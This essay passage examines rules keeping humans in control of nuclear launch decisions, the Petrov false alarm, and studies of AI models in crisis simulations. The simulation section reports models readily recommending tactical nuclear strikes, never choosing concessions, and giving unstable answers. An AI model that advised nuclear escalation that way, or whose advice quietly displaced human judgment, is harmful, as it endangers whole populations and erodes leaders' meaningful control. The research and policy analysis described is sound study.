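The rule on AI and nuclear launch resembles the laser ban more than a ban on autonomous weapons would, because it covers one decision that leaders already want to keep for themselves. In June 2022 Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. That October the United States promised in its review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop". Britain, the United States and France also made a joint promise that year in a paper for the conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

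China joined in on 16 November 2024, when President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress put a statement of policy into its annual defence law, saying that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A stricter bill from 2023, which did not pass, would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

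The promises differ in how much they cover:

| Source | Operative words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The launch decision, and arguably the advice and warnings behind it |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The launch decision |
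| UN General Assembly, 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | The whole system, including advice and warnings |

The last of these comes from *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The non-binding resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

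No nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Yet *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine, all except Israel and North Korea, as having promised human control in some form.

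The American, British and French governments said the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject before the General Assembly did. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained in the earlier committee vote. Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* reports that Japan wanted to balance AI's risks and opportunities. These governments seem willing to promise human control in their own words, but not to let other countries define it or ask how they maintain it.

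The most recent promise is the vaguest. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. That quotation comes from a television interview, not the text of an agreement. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

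Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it may require less human control. He said humans should be "involved" in military decisions that AI makes, whereas Biden and Xi had said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries have also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This channel might be more useful in a crisis than another general promise.

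### Deciding, advising and warning

Software could do at least three jobs in a nuclear launch. Early-warning systems detect missiles and assess whether an attack is real. Advisers and planners tell the leader what is happening and which responses are possible. The leader then decides whether to launch. Governments have been clearest about this last job, which is also the one they are least likely to hand over to software.

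Suppose early-warning software reports an attack with 99 percent confidence. Other software drafts and ranks three possible responses, and a president with six minutes to decide picks the top one. This keeps the promise Biden and Xi made, because a human made the decision, but everything the president knew about the attack came from software.

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) notes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty already use older AI techniques in their command systems. It warns that fear of falling behind could push them to add newer ones before anyone knows whether they are reliable. RSIS explains that reliability is hard to establish because developers have very little data from real nuclear crises, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in an actual one. It adds that an enemy could corrupt the data a system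 learns from, and that officers under pressure may trust a computer's answer because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

### Stanislav Petrov

People usually argue for keeping humans in nuclear decisions by telling the story of an early-warning officer. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when new Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the superpowers were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

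Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had thought the odds were about fifty-fifty. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

The story became widely known in the 1990s. Petrov gave interviews, won prizes and appeared in a film about that night, so people could hear from a witness to a danger that had harmed nobody. Unlike a scenario writer, he could describe from experience what it was like to doubt a machine with very little time to think.

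The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be too strong, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. Better software might also have recognised that sunlight had triggered the alarm. Humans cause false alarms too. In 1979, American warning screens showed a huge Soviet attack because a training exercise had got into the live system.

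Petrov's job was to judge a warning, not to decide on a launch, so a government could replace him with software and still keep the narrowest version of the rule, the promise Biden and Xi made. The 2022 wording about "informing" decisions comes closer to protecting his job. Petrov was useful because he had reasons to doubt the satellites and could check their warning against other evidence. An officer with neither advantage might have passed on the alarm.

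Two other features of the rule help make up for the absence of victims. Like the nuclear taboo, it draws a bright line, which people can understand without knowing how AI works. It also appeals to leaders' interest in their own power, because no president wants a machine to start a war without presidential approval. Eisenhower and Dulles resented the taboo because it took an option away from them, whereas a promise to keep humans in control protects a leader's authority over the weapons.

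### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what AI models might advise by having them play national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 crisis games between two nuclear-armed superpowers, with three models in the leaders' roles. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

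At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached a threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Some of this escalation was accidental. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. This caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after it had chosen something slightly or considerably less drastic. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. The figures for tactical use may also include a few accidents, though hardly enough to change the overall pattern.

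Payne found little trace of the taboo in the models' written reasoning. Claude and Gemini mostly treated nuclear weapons as one more way to put pressure on an opponent. In one game Gemini wrote that crossing the nuclear threshold "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets but never expressed horror at using nuclear weapons. The models did treat all-out war as a serious boundary, so they seem to have drawn the line between tactical and strategic weapons rather than between conventional and nuclear ones. They never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a small gesture to complete surrender.

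Payne suggests that the taboo may rest partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, which models can describe without feeling anything. If so, survivor testimony might restrain a president but would not restrain the software advising him. But the models were presumably trained on a great deal of that testimony, along with Cold War books that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne also considers whether the human taboo is weaker than it looks, because no crisis since 1945 has put it under enough pressure.

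The games put the models under heavy pressure. In some scenarios, the player was told that its opportunity might not come again, and 12 of the 21 games had a deadline after which the side that was behind lost for good. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 percent of those without one. In 1953, Eisenhower worried that his allies would be appalled if he used the bomb, but in some of Payne's scenarios allies might desert a leader who backed down.

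No humans played the same games, so nobody knows whether people would have shown more restraint. Many Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey also chose a nuclear strike, and Eisenhower discussed the target at Kaesong in much the same practical tone as the models. Professional officials might behave differently.

Jensen and colleagues got a very different result in August 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them on escalation, and gave them to eight models as multiple-choice questions. They varied the country in the leading role and some of the wording, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but chose to threaten their use 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues see the low rate of use as consistent with the taboo, but worry that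 the higher rate of threats could help make nuclear threats seem normal.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would see at least one nuclear strike, which is still only half of what Payne found. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so newer or better models cannot explain the rest. The most likely explanation is the set-up, because a model that answers one question has no earlier moves to defend and no approaching deadline.

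The models' answers on the benchmark were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of the escalation cases. In 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

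Neither study shows what would happen in a real crisis. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and a government would probably use a specially built system with secret data. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and the fixed list of choices they gave the models left out actions such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Neither study tested whether a human adviser would accept a model's recommendation. The results on stability may matter most for a rule about advice, because an adviser who asks once and gets a confident recommendation can't know that asking again might have produced the opposite.

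### What the rule costs

Sceptics can argue that governments have promised only what they were going to do anyway. When the United States accepted the ban on blinding lasers, it gave up a weapon its army was about to buy. No nuclear-armed government has announced cancelling an AI system because of its promises about nuclear launch, so there is no similar evidence that those promises have restrained anyone.

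A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may still give up something useful by following the rule. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate even if Moscow had been destroyed. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would still make the final decision, but Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version. In 2019 two American defence specialists proposed that the United States build something similar with AI. Payne cites experiments suggesting that a threat to retaliate automatically may be more believable because nobody could call it off. If missiles become faster or leaders feel less safe, automatic retaliation could look as useful as gas did in 1915.

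Nobody outside a government can check whether it is keeping its promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans. Inspectors can count missiles, but no nuclear power would let them read the software in its command bunkers, and it could change that software after they left. Even a perfect inspection might show only that a human still has to press a button, not whether that person has the time, information and authority to refuse.

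A promise that nobody can verify may still matter inside the government that made it. It gives officers and engineers a reason to object when somebody proposes an automatic system, and legislators a standard to write into law. The nuclear taboo also worked without inspectors, but a country could break this promise for years without anyone else finding out.

The rule does not cover most of the software that worries the sceptics. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), a report by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear systems. Existing efforts had mostly focused on human control of the launch decision, and SIPRI wanted governments to look beyond it. Promising to keep humans in control of warnings and advice would be harder, because governments expect AI to help with both.

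More specific rules might be easier for a government to apply to itself. Petrov could compare the satellite warning with ground radar, and the United States also looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor before it treats a warning as an attack. If the same AI system interpreted data from both sensors, one mistake could produce a false confirmation. A government could require a separate AI system for each sensor without telling its rivals how the systems worked, but none of the three promises in the table includes this requirement.
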